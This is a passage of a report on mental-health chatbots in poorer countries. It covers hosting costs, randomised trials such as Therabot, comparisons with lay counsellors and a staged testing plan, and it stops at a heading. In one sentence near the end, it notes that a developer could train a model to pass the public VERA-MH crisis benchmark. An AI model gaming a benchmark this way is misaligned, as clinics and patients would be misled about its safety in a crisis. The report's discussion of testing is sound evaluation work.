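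Buying a machine can be cheaper than renting one if the clinic keeps it busy. Chang and colleagues note that models of 13 to 24 billion parameters fit on a single RTX 4090, a card made for gaming computers. Suppose a computer with that card costs $3,000, import taxes add 25%, and it lasts three years. If it draws 300 watts on average and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the total is about $148 a month, compared with $650 to rent the same card all month from Runpod. The clinic would still need to run 1,400 courses a month to break even with GPT-6 Luna. A clinic with frequent power cuts would also need a battery or generator, and if the only machine breaks down, the service stops until somebody can import a part.

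### When the service needs a fine-tuned model

Hosted open-weight models are cheap because customers share them. Thousands of customers use the same copy of Llama, so the host's machines are rarely idle. A model that a clinic has fine-tuned for its own patients has only one customer, so the host may charge the clinic for the whole machine. In xpay's price list, DeepInfra charges $1.79 an hour, or about $1,300 a month, to run a customer's own model on an H100, a powerful data-centre card.

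The fine-tuning itself is cheap. The 11 hours that Shamiri's team needed to adapt Whisper would cost about $8 on an L4 GPU. People need far longer to check and prepare the training examples.

OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning to new customers. Existing customers can keep training models for some months, and can use them until OpenAI retires the base models. The Nigerian team that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to score answers in Pidgin could not start that project with OpenAI today. Customers who already have a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 pay $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, or about $5 for a ten-session course with caching. At that price, self-hosting on an L4 GPU breaks even at about 100 courses a month, so it makes the most financial sense for a service that needs its own fine-tuned model and has a steady flow of patients.

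### Prices that change

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, and two years later it was still falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Estimates also vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a fall of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another.

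OpenAI's cheapest models have also fallen in price. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July, from about $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, three weeks after it introduced GPT-5.6. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10. Axios adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Open-weight models may therefore lower costs even for clinics that use only proprietary ones.

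Falling prices for proprietary models weaken the case for buying hardware. If hardware breaks even against a proprietary model at 315 courses a month, a 13-fold drop in that model's price over a year would raise the break-even point to about 4,100. Rents for graphics cards haven't fallen like this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the price in completed deals rose 4.6% over a month in the autumn. Hardware owners still benefit somewhat from newer models, because each generation of small open-weight models does more on the same card.

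But the price of a particular model may not fall. GPT-4o's standard input price is 25 times GPT-6 Luna's. A service that has carefully tested GPT-4o with its patients has to keep paying that price or repeat the tests on a newer model to get the savings.

Prices can also go up. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on 30 November 2026. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may not be paying the full cost. If investors stopped, a clinic that depended on a model sold by only one company would be the most exposed to a price rise.

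Exchange rates affect the cost of both kinds of model. OpenAI, Runpod and DeepInfra all list their prices in US dollars. If the local currency loses 30% of its value against the dollar, the same bill rises by 43% in local money, while the grant or ministry budget that pays it may stay the same. A clinic that runs a model on a machine it already owns avoids this until the machine needs replacing.

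Donated credits hide these costs for a while. Runpod, for example, has offered early-stage start-ups and machine-learning researchers up to $25,000 of free computing. The full amount would rent one L4 for about four years, or the eight A100s for two months. A team with free credits has little reason to choose the smaller machine, and may build a service that it cannot afford to run once the credits are gone. It would be safer to design the service around the full price and spend the credits on testing.

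### The people around the model

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out supervision, data management, infrastructure and setting up the service, all of which both kinds of model need.

As a rough comparison, if the imaginary district spent its whole $20,000 on wages for its five or six specialists, each would earn about $3,600 a year, or $2 an hour. Actual pay varies widely and may come from other budgets, but even at this low rate, staff time soon costs more than the tokens. Ten sessions cost as much as about three minutes of a specialist's time with GPT-6 Luna, or 48 minutes with GPT-6.1 Sol. Five minutes of supervisor review per session would cost more than either model.

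Crisis work costs even more. The risk classifier in the earlier example produced 67 alerts for every 1,000 conversations. If each alert takes 15 minutes to follow up, that is about 17 hours of work, or $34 at $2 an hour, compared with about $10 for the tokens in all 1,000 conversations with GPT-6 Luna. The hours matter more than the dollars, because 17 hours is nearly half the working week of one of the district's few specialists. Having somebody on call day and night takes 168 hours a week, which would cost about $17,500 a year at the same rate. That is nearly the whole budget, although on-call rates are usually lower.

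A service has to test a model before launch and again with every new version. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes reading each of 200 test conversations, they need about 67 hours in total. A service that uses translation also needs bilingual staff to check a sample of messages in both directions. A service that stays on one open-weight version can postpone retesting.

Self-hosting also requires paying someone to keep the server secure and running. If a part-time engineer costs $500 a month, the fixed cost of the L4 doubles, and so does every break-even figure in its row of the table. These wages are often the largest cost difference between the two kinds of model, but comparisons based only on token prices omit them.

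Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues cite evidence that digital mental health programmes cost more than ordinary care at first and become cheaper per patient as more patients use them. That favours large shared services over single clinics, whichever kind of model they use.

To judge whether a tool is cost-effective, a service needs to know how much it improves patients' health as well as what it costs. In *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write that versions of DeepSeek with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters allow "cost-effective deployment" in local clinics, but they also note that few randomised trials have tested DeepSeek's clinical effectiveness. The Peruvian team didn't claim that its chatbot was cost-effective, because it had token prices but no measure of whether the chatbot helped anyone.

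## Have any of these tools been shown to help patients?

A few of these tools have been shown to help patients, at least for some weeks. In most of the tests described so far, raters judged a model's replies. A randomised trial instead gives a tool to randomly chosen patients and measures whether they end up feeling better than the others. In the best-known trial, symptoms fell more among patients given a chatbot built on open-weight models than among those on a waiting list. Chatbots have done less well against stronger comparisons, and very few trials have been run in countries with little mental health care.

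### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States began developing Therabot in 2019 and published their trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that they recruited 210 adults across the country through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They were randomly assigned to use the Therabot app (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The waiting-list group got the app after eight weeks.

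| Condition | Average fall in symptoms among Therabot users | Effect size compared with the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | 31% | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | 19% | 0.63–0.82 |

The percentages come from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) and the effect sizes from the NEJM AI paper. An effect size is the difference between two groups' results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Effect sizes let researchers compare results from different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

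The percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they compare users with themselves at the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel worst, so many improve without any treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is the better estimate of what Therabot added. Scores varied by about 6 points, and dividing the difference by that variation gives an effect size of about 0.6. The paper's higher figures come from a more complex statistical model.

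A difference of that size is still worthwhile, because the average user improved by more than five points, the threshold for a meaningful change, while the average person on the waiting list did not. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment. In that respect they resembled the people advocates of such tools most want to reach, though they lived in a rich country and had smartphones.

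But a waiting list is a weak comparison. Participants knew whether they were getting Therabot or waiting, and hope alone can change how someone fills in a questionnaire. Some people on the list may also have put off looking for other help until their turn came. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the study, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of the best cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so he was comparing Therabot's patients with patients in other studies. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with an active treatment and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

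MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages. The team stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, in addition to the 13 times, mentioned earlier, when it corrected a bad reply. About 100 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. The team therefore stepped in about once for every 930 messages, or once for every four users. At that rate, a service with 1,000 users would need to step in about 280 times in two months, and staff would have to read about 260,000 messages, or rely on software, to find those cases.

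The trial tested Therabot together with its supervisors, so nobody knows how users would have fared without supervision. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the paper's first author, said when it was published that no such system was ready to work alone in mental health.

### Therabot and the case for open weights

Therabot provides the best evidence that a tool based on open-weight models can help patients. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that it combined Falcon-7B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, with Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its developers fine-tuned both with QLoRA, which compresses the original weights and trains only a much smaller set of added ones, so fine-tuning can run on far cheaper equipment. A team including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist wrote the training conversations between a therapist and a patient to imitate cognitive behavioural therapy. A separate program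 screened users' messages for signs of a crisis.

Both models date from 2023, and a current open-weight model of either size would beat them on almost any benchmark. So a service doesn't necessarily need the newest model to help people with depression. It may need good examples, a crisis filter and attentive staff, but the trial can't show which of these mattered, because every user got all of them. The trial also didn't compare the fine-tuned models with the originals, or with a proprietary model given the same instructions and supervision.

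Clinics can download Falcon-7B and Llama 2, but not Therabot. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Therabot is available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz couldn't say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Other companies sell unrelated products under the same name, including one built on GPT-4, so a health service offered "Therabot" should ask which one it is. A team that wanted to copy the original would have to write its own training conversations in its own language and run its own trial. Llama 2 70B, though downloadable, needs about 35 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, more than an ordinary gaming card has.

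More results may come soon. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that several more trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, but gave no results. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to patients, so independent trials would be particularly useful.

Some newer studies have no comparison group. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, measuring their symptoms every two weeks for six weeks and again at week ten. Such a study can show whether people keep using a tool, but not that the tool helped, since people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points with no chatbot.

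### What pooled trials show

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 14 randomised trials, including Therabot's, and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, or a little under 2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation of scores is 6 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the data are compatible with an average benefit anywhere from almost none to medium.

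The number of people in the analysis is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give it as 6,314, but the sample sizes they list for the 14 trials add up to 2,375. The smaller figure is more credible, because their wider review counts only 5,469 people across 26 studies, including these 14. They may have reached 6,314 by counting people once for each outcome, such as depression and anxiety.

For a clinic choosing a tool, the average effect matters less than how much the effect varies between tools and settings. The prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar tool would probably fall, runs from −0.85 to 1.67 for these trials. A tool at the top of that range would work better than almost any other treatment in psychiatry, while one at the bottom would leave its users much worse off than people who didn't get it.

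This interval doesn't quite fit the average that Zhang and colleagues report beside it. A prediction interval normally has the average effect at its centre, but the centre of this one is 0.41. That matches a simpler analysis elsewhere in the paper, which treats all 44 results as if they came from separate trials, so the interval probably comes from there. The main model's own figures allow a rough check:

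- variation between trials: 0.332
- variation between outcomes within a trial: 0.039
- uncertainty about the average: 0.14² ≈ 0.020
- total: 0.391, with a square root of about 0.63

The interval extending 2.1 times that distance on either side of 0.30 is about −1.0 to 1.6. The correction changes little. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.30, about three in ten would be below zero.

A result below zero doesn't always mean the chatbot did harm. In 28 of the 44 results, the comparison group got something else, such as a self-help book or ordinary care, so a negative result could mean only that the chatbot helped less than the alternative. The trials also differ so much that some of the variation in results has little to do with therapy. Two took place in English lessons in China and measured students' anxiety. A third used ChatGPT to answer questions from patients consenting to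 knee replacements, and a fourth gave patients information about anaesthesia before an operation. In a fifth, people chatted for 20 minutes with Replika, a companion chatbot. A clinic that wants to treat depression can learn little from these five trials.

The results for depression alone were somewhat better, with an average effect of 0.49 and a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.96. For anxiety the average was 0.43, but the interval included zero. Chatbots meant mainly for company and emotional support did better than those built for a particular task. But nobody randomised people between the two types, and the task group included tools that were not designed to treat distress. The finding is also a little worrying because companion chatbots can encourage dependence.

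None of the 14 trials had a low risk of bias. Zhang and colleagues had some concerns about nine, including Therabot's, and rated five as high risk. They conclude that trials with significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to appear as others. Correcting for that imbalance should have lowered the average effect, but their correction raised it from 0.41 to 0.54, so they may have read the ratio backwards.

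A second meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025), combined 15 studies of language-model chatbots and older, rule-based ones to test whether the language models do better. A rule-based chatbot follows a script, so it can't improvise a dangerous reply, though it can give a reply that doesn't fit what someone tells it.

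| Type of chatbot | Depression: effect (95% confidence interval) | Anxiety: effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The language models have higher averages, but their intervals are so wide that they might be much better or much worse than the scripts. The only result whose interval excludes zero is a small benefit from rule-based chatbots for depression. Individual trials of scripted chatbots have found larger benefits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first trial of Woebot, in which college students used a scripted programme for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 of a standard deviation more than it did among students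 who received only information.

Du and colleagues think rule-based chatbots suit places with few psychological resources. This is reasonable for mild depression, because a script can work by text message, costs almost nothing to run and needs checking only once in each language. A service deciding between an open-weight and a proprietary model should therefore first ask whether it needs a language model at all.

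### Stronger comparisons

Three trials compared a language model with something better than a waiting list, and none found that the specially built tool reduced symptoms more.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind leads users through solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which people look for small steps that would improve their situation. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. All were adult native English speakers, mostly in North America, and none was in psychiatric treatment.

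Both chatbots improved PHQ-9 depression scores more than the questionnaires did, by 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots' results were almost the same, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference of 0.4 in either direction. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group.

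This is a problem for anyone planning to build a specialized app, because its users may do no better than they would with the free chatbot already on their phones. Greater safety could still justify a specialized app. This trial reported no safety incidents in any group, but with 147 participants, none of them in psychiatric treatment, it was unlikely to detect a difference in safety.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic Care, an app that uses GPT-4 with added safety software. The study recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, 322 had the app, and most of the rest had a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression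 fell by about the same amount in both groups.

So a chatbot can hold people's attention for longer than a workbook without making them feel better than the workbook does. The researchers, most of whom work for the company that makes Limbic, point out that people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but those people may have been more motivated. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either the app or the workbook helped. But a clinic can print a workbook and use it without a connection, a crisis filter or a server.

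The third trial comes closest to comparing a chatbot with lay counsellors. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided 90 anxious young adults in China equally among a chatbot, student counsellors and no treatment. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 with instructions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and ran in the messaging app QQ. The counsellors were ten undergraduates with three months' training, which included practice on simulated clients, and a specialist supervised them. Both treatment groups chatted in Chinese for four weeks, and the researchers told everyone that the therapist was an AI.

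Anxiety fell in both the chatbot group and the human-counsellor group, but in the main analysis neither did significantly better than the untreated group. Among those who completed the study, the human counsellors seemed to have an advantage. People in the chatbot group also felt that the treatment had helped them less. In interviews, they valued the chatbot's availability and consistency, while the counsellor group described their "AI" as more flexible and supportive.

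With 30 people in each group, this trial could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.7 or more, so it doesn't show that either treatment fails. Telling people that their counsellor was a machine kept expectations equal, but it also removed some of what a human offers, such as the knowledge that another person cares. The paper's timeline is also confusing. It says that the team decided in April 2024, after collecting the data, whom to include in this analysis, but that the trial ran from August to October.

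### Trials in poorer countries

Zhang and colleagues write that 15 of their 26 studies took place outside the rich Western world, which sounds encouraging for global mental health. Ten of the 15 were in China, and the others were in Japan, Singapore, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine. None was in Africa, India or Latin America, and none was in a low-income country. These are the trials in their meta-analysis from mainland China, Pakistan and Ukraine, apart from the English lessons and the knee surgery:

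| Country | Tool | People | Length | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | 92 | 4 weeks | Some concerns |
| Ukraine | Elomia | 82 | 4 weeks | High |
| China | Emohaa | 247 | 3 weeks | Some concerns |
| China | XiaoE | 148 | 1 week | Some concerns |
| China | Philobot | 79 | 4 days | High |

Most of these people were young adults, with an average age of 21 in the Ukrainian trial and 19 in the XiaoE trial. Only the XiaoE trial specifically recruited people with symptoms of depression. Elomia used RoBERTa, an open-weight model from 2019 that is much better at sorting text than at writing it. Emohaa and Philobot relied partly on scripts. Philobot did no better than a self-help book at building resilience, which was one of its aims. The Chinese tools conversed in Chinese, so their results are a poor guide to how well such tools would work in Hausa or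 Nepali.

Dropout is a serious weakness in several trials. If more people leave one group than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable, because those who feel worst often leave first. Dropout rates differed between groups by 24 percentage points in the XiaoE trial and by 34 points in a 124-person trial in Hong Kong that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. Patients who pay for their own data or share a phone will probably drop out even more often.

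Some countries have tools but no trial of this kind. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe Wellness Buddy, a chatbot for Kenyan students whose developers trained it on invented conversations and on public ones they hadn't adapted to Kenya. The 14 trials don't include it or any tool for para-counsellors in Bangladesh, whose assistant is still in development. A health ministry in Africa or South Asia that wants evidence from its own patients will probably have to pay for the trial.

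### Open-weight against proprietary

None of these trials randomly assigned some patients to an open-weight model and others to a proprietary one, so comparing the two on patient outcomes means comparing results from separate trials.

| Tool | Model | Kind | Compared with | Extra improvement in symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Falcon-7B and Llama 2 70B | Open-weight | Waiting list | About 0.6 on the PHQ-9, by simple division |
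| ChatGPT | Mostly GPT-4o | Proprietary | Questionnaires only | 0.44 on the PHQ-9 |
| Chinese chatbot | GPT-3.5 | Proprietary | No treatment | None significant, for anxiety |
| Limbic Care | GPT-4 | Proprietary | Workbook | None overall |

This table is not good evidence that open-weight models work better, because the trials differed in other ways. Therabot's users started with more severe problems than ChatGPT's, so they had more room to improve. They also used their chatbot for longer, and a research team monitored them. Limbic Care's trial used a much harder comparison. The results might have been the same if Therabot had used GPT-4 and Limbic Care had used Llama 2.

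One practical advantage of open-weight models is that a team can keep giving patients the version it tested in a trial. A trial takes years to plan, run and publish, and someone who opens ChatGPT now won't get the version that Kuta and colleagues tested in the winter of 2024–25. Their result may still hold for later versions, but nobody has checked.

### Lay counsellors

Most of these trials test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. In many poor countries, the more useful comparison is with a trained lay counsellor, and the evidence for lay counsellors is much stronger. *Psychological Treatments for the World* (Singla, Kohrt and colleagues, 2017) combined 27 trials of treatment by non-specialists in low- and middle-income countries and found an average effect of 0.49 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.62).

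This is the same average that Zhang's team found for chatbots and depression, but the chatbots' interval is more than three times as wide. The lay counsellors' trials also resemble real services more closely, as two of the best known show:

- **Zimbabwe.** Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the Friendship Bench with 573 patients at clinics in Harare. After six months, 14% of those who had seen a lay counsellor still had depression according to the PHQ-9, compared with 50% of those who had received improved ordinary care.
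- **India.** Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2017), in *The Healthy Activity Program*, tested six to eight sessions with a lay counsellor for 495 people in Goa with moderately severe or severe depression. After three months, 64% of them had recovered, compared with 39% of those who had improved ordinary care alone. The effect size was 0.48.

These counsellors were compared with another form of care rather than a waiting list, and their patients did better. They treated patients in ordinary clinics and in local languages, and the benefit was still there months later. No chatbot trial described above has shown all of this, and none has followed patients in a poor country for six months.

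Replacing lay counsellors with a chatbot would therefore mean giving up a treatment with good evidence for one with weak evidence. In Goa, the counsellors produced about 25 extra recoveries for every 100 patients, and there is no comparable figure for chatbots. The low price of tokens would be a poor reason to switch, particularly if the counsellors then left and the programme couldn't easily hire them back.

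The comparison matters less where no counsellor exists, or where a programme has a long queue. It also isn't evidence against giving the model to counsellors, but none of these trials tested this. A trial could randomly assign some counsellors to use the tool, then compare their patients' PHQ-9 scores with those of the other counsellors' patients. Shamiri's planned trial in Kenya may be one of the first to test whether such a tool helps the people being counselled.

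## What testing should come before use when the alternative is no care?

People disagree about how much testing a chatbot needs before a health service gives it to patients who have no other care. Some argue that delay leads to deaths where nobody is getting treatment, and that poorer countries can't afford rich countries' standards of evidence. Others argue that poor patients shouldn't bear a risk that nobody would impose on rich ones, that a bad tool can be worse than none, and that where there are no specialists, nobody can step in when the tool fails.

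The case for testing first is stronger, at least for chatbots that patients use alone. Most of the testing can be done in months rather than years, and some patients can use the tool during the testing.

### The case against waiting

Few people argue outright for skipping the tests, but *Is AI Better Than Nothing?* (2024), a blog post about students who can't get counselling, comes close. It notes that researchers stop some medical trials early (1.7%, by its figure) because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong, and it applies this reasoning to AI counselling. But researchers can stop a trial early only after starting one and seeing overwhelming results.

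This attitude is also becoming more common in politics. Torous and Cipriani observe in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that American rhetoric about AI in mental health has moved from "do no harm" towards "try it first".

The argument is stronger where care is scarcer, as in Nigeria. In *Is chatbot therapy better than nothing where care is scarce?*, Herkewitz retells the story of Joy Adeboye, a woman in Abuja who turned to a chatbot in desperation and felt less alone for the first time in months.

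The argument is stronger when it starts from the likely benefit. In pooled trials, chatbots have reduced depression slightly on average. Someone with mild depression and no other help will therefore probably benefit somewhat from trying one, and testing delays that benefit.

The lack of other care is a good reason to test quickly, but not to skip testing. Testing delays use only once, while a service may go on using an ineffective tool for years. Staff are unlikely to notice that the tool is ineffective, because many patients improve anyway. The money and staff time spent on it could have gone to training more lay counsellors, whose benefit is much better established.

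Patients without a clinic's chatbot also often have another option, such as a general chatbot. Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, surveyed 511 young people at psychiatric clinics in Hong Kong and found that 66.2% had used a general chatbot for emotional concerns. Hong Kong is a rich city, so the share in rural Nigeria is probably much lower. But anyone who can open a clinic's app on a smartphone can usually open ChatGPT too. By offering its own chatbot, the clinic endorses it, which may lead patients to trust it more and look for less help elsewhere.

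### The case for caution

Bond argues in *AI Therapy May Help with Mental Health* that innovation should never outpace ethics. Most people would agree, but the principle doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

The more specific objections are about scale and fairness. Human therapists make mistakes, but BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* points out that human therapists aren't risky at scale. A lay counsellor with a bad habit affects perhaps a few dozen clients a year, whereas a chatbot with a similar fault repeats it with every user until somebody notices. Context's *The (AI) therapist is in* reports researchers' warning that cheap AI therapy could reinforce inequalities in care, as it would if rich patients kept their therapists and poor ones got an untested program.

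People in poor countries also have reason to distrust experiments designed elsewhere. Herkewitz mentions a US-funded hepatitis trial on newborns in Guinea-Bissau, which the head of the World Health Organization publicly condemned, and doubts that a similar trial could survive legal and ethical challenges in the United States. Testing can therefore be unfair too, so a chatbot study needs a local ethics committee, real consent and a benefit for the community that takes part.

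Briana Vecchione, who studies chatbot therapy at the research institute Data & Society, told Herkewitz that a chatbot may be better than nothing if people use it responsibly, but that it matters what other care the chatbot replaces. "No care" usually means no professional care. A woman with no psychiatrist may still have a sister or a pastor who listens, and she loses some of that support if she confides in a chatbot instead.

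### Patients alone, or counsellors with a tool

The arguments for early use and for thorough testing are both strongest for direct counselling, because people with no other care have the most to gain from a chatbot and nobody to turn to if it fails. A service can reduce this conflict by starting with people in mild distress, for whom a poor reply is less likely to be dangerous. It should do the most testing before offering the chatbot to people with severe depression, even though they need help most.

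The question is much easier to settle when the tool supports a lay counsellor. The client already has care, so a delay deprives nobody of treatment, and the counsellor can catch a mistake before it reaches the client. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?* compares practice on simulated patients to a flight simulator and describes its risks as easier to manage. A programme could reasonably start using a patient simulator once local clinicians have tried it and found its patients believable.

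*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, which interviewed South African users of HIV services, also concludes that a chatbot shouldn't be used alone and recommends making it one layer of a system that leads people to human care.

A programme can test whether its counsellors catch mistakes by planting errors, such as ignoring a hint of suicide, in 20 practice drafts and counting how many the counsellors send unchanged. If they miss several, the tool needs the same testing as one that talks to patients without a counsellor's review.

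### A path in six stages

A service that wants patients to use a chatbot alone could go through these stages. The thresholds are suggestions, and a service should set its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | Patients exposed | What the service must show before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | None | A written account of who the tool is for, whom it excludes, what counts as harm and who can switch it off |
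| Test in the local language | None | Local clinicians find the replies correct and appropriate to messages in patients' own words |
| Simulate crises | None | No dangerous failure in at least 300 varied conversations of 20 or more turns |
| Supervised pilot | 30 to 50 | Staff receive every alert and answer it within the agreed time |
| Controlled trial | A few hundred | Patients do better than with usual care, or nearly as well as with a lay counsellor |
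| Monitored use | Everyone | Failures stay below a limit set in advance |

A tool that drafts replies for counsellors needs the same early stages of testing plus the planted-error test, but its pilot can be shorter. A practice simulator needs only the first two stages. Legal approval is separate from this testing.

### Defining the use

Lo and colleagues are following a similar order with CARES-MDD, a chatbot that writes in Hong Kong Cantonese. They intend it to support people with depression who are already in psychiatric care, and they exclude diagnosis, emergency care and managing suicide risk without a human. They plan technical and safety checks, then a feasibility study, and only then a trial of whether it works.

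A service has to plan for every group it excludes, because telling people not to use it doesn't keep them away. Torous and Cipriani mention a company that built a model specifically for therapy and tells users in crisis that they are not allowed to use it. People in crisis will often write to it anyway.

Torous and Cipriani think this field most urgently needs a definition of harm and adverse events. A usable definition would cover suicide attempts, missed disclosures, new psychotic symptoms and conversations read by a violent partner. It should also cover dependence, because users have told Vecchione they feel unsure when to stop, and companies tend to design chatbots to keep people talking. A service can record how many hours people spend chatting and treat a steep rise as a warning.

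### Testing in the patients' language

Published tests are a poor substitute for local ones. In *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, Vota (2026) complains that the main benchmarks are in English and follow North American and European practice. He cites researchers at ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish institute, who gave leading models crisis messages from 12 datasets. The replies were often generic or wrong for the user's location, and the worst were about self-harm.

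A local test can start with a few hundred messages that counsellors and former patients write in the words people use. Clinicians then judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The comparison can include a free chatbot such as ChatGPT to show whether the service's own tool is better than what people already have.

Clinicians may disagree sharply, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight qualities. Despite shared instructions, their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one cared most about cultural fit.

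The Korean study by Han and colleagues seems to contradict this, since its ten psychiatrists reached an agreement of 0.45 to 0.68 on safety, but those figures are the reliability of all ten ratings averaged together. A standard conversion puts the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating at only about 0.08 to 0.17. Han and colleagues could detect a safety gap because averaging ten ratings partly cancelled out the differences between psychiatrists. If a clinic asks only two clinicians to score safety from 1 to 5, the scores will depend mostly on which two it chose.

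Agreement is much higher when clinicians answer narrow questions about what the chatbot did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a 30-item form for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One item is whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. After training, the clinicians' agreement was 0.77. A small service should use a similar checklist, and its clinicians should discuss every reply that any of them calls unsafe instead of averaging the scores.

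### Simulating crises

In a simulated crisis, another language model or an actor plays a patient who reveals the danger gradually. VERA-MH does this with ten invented patients of different risk levels, some open and some guarded. K-Bench, described earlier, has 160 cases involving some risk, including 89 in which the danger is imminent.

The two benchmarks suit different purposes. VERA-MH's code is public, so a clinic can translate it, change the crisis services and run it on its own model, but a developer could also train a model to pass it. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's conversations secret to prevent that, so a clinic can't run the test on a chatbot it has adapted. The mental health provider Spring Health developed VERA-MH and Kivira Health partly funded K-Bench, and both companies have products to sell.

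Neither has fully shown that its simulated patients are realistic in a crisis. Vowels and colleagues compared theirs with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot, but the original studies had excluded anyone at risk. The clinicians who rated VERA-MH had mixed opinions about how realistic its patients were. Twenty turns can also be too few. Some K-Bench conversations ended before the model reached safety planning or referral, and the scoring left those steps out.

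Better tests for poor countries need money. In September 2026, Anthropic closed applications for $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects wellbeing. According to Vota, a typical grant is $500,000 to $1.5 million, every funded test must be free for others to use, and Anthropic can't veto or delay the findings. Its guidance to applicants mentions slang, cultural norms and local crisis resources. Anthropic is still paying for tests of products like its own. A $500,000 grant equals about 25 years of government mental health spending in the imaginary district of 500,000 people, so a shared test in Hausa or Bangla is a far better use of the money than a separate one for each clinic.

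### What 300 clean tests prove

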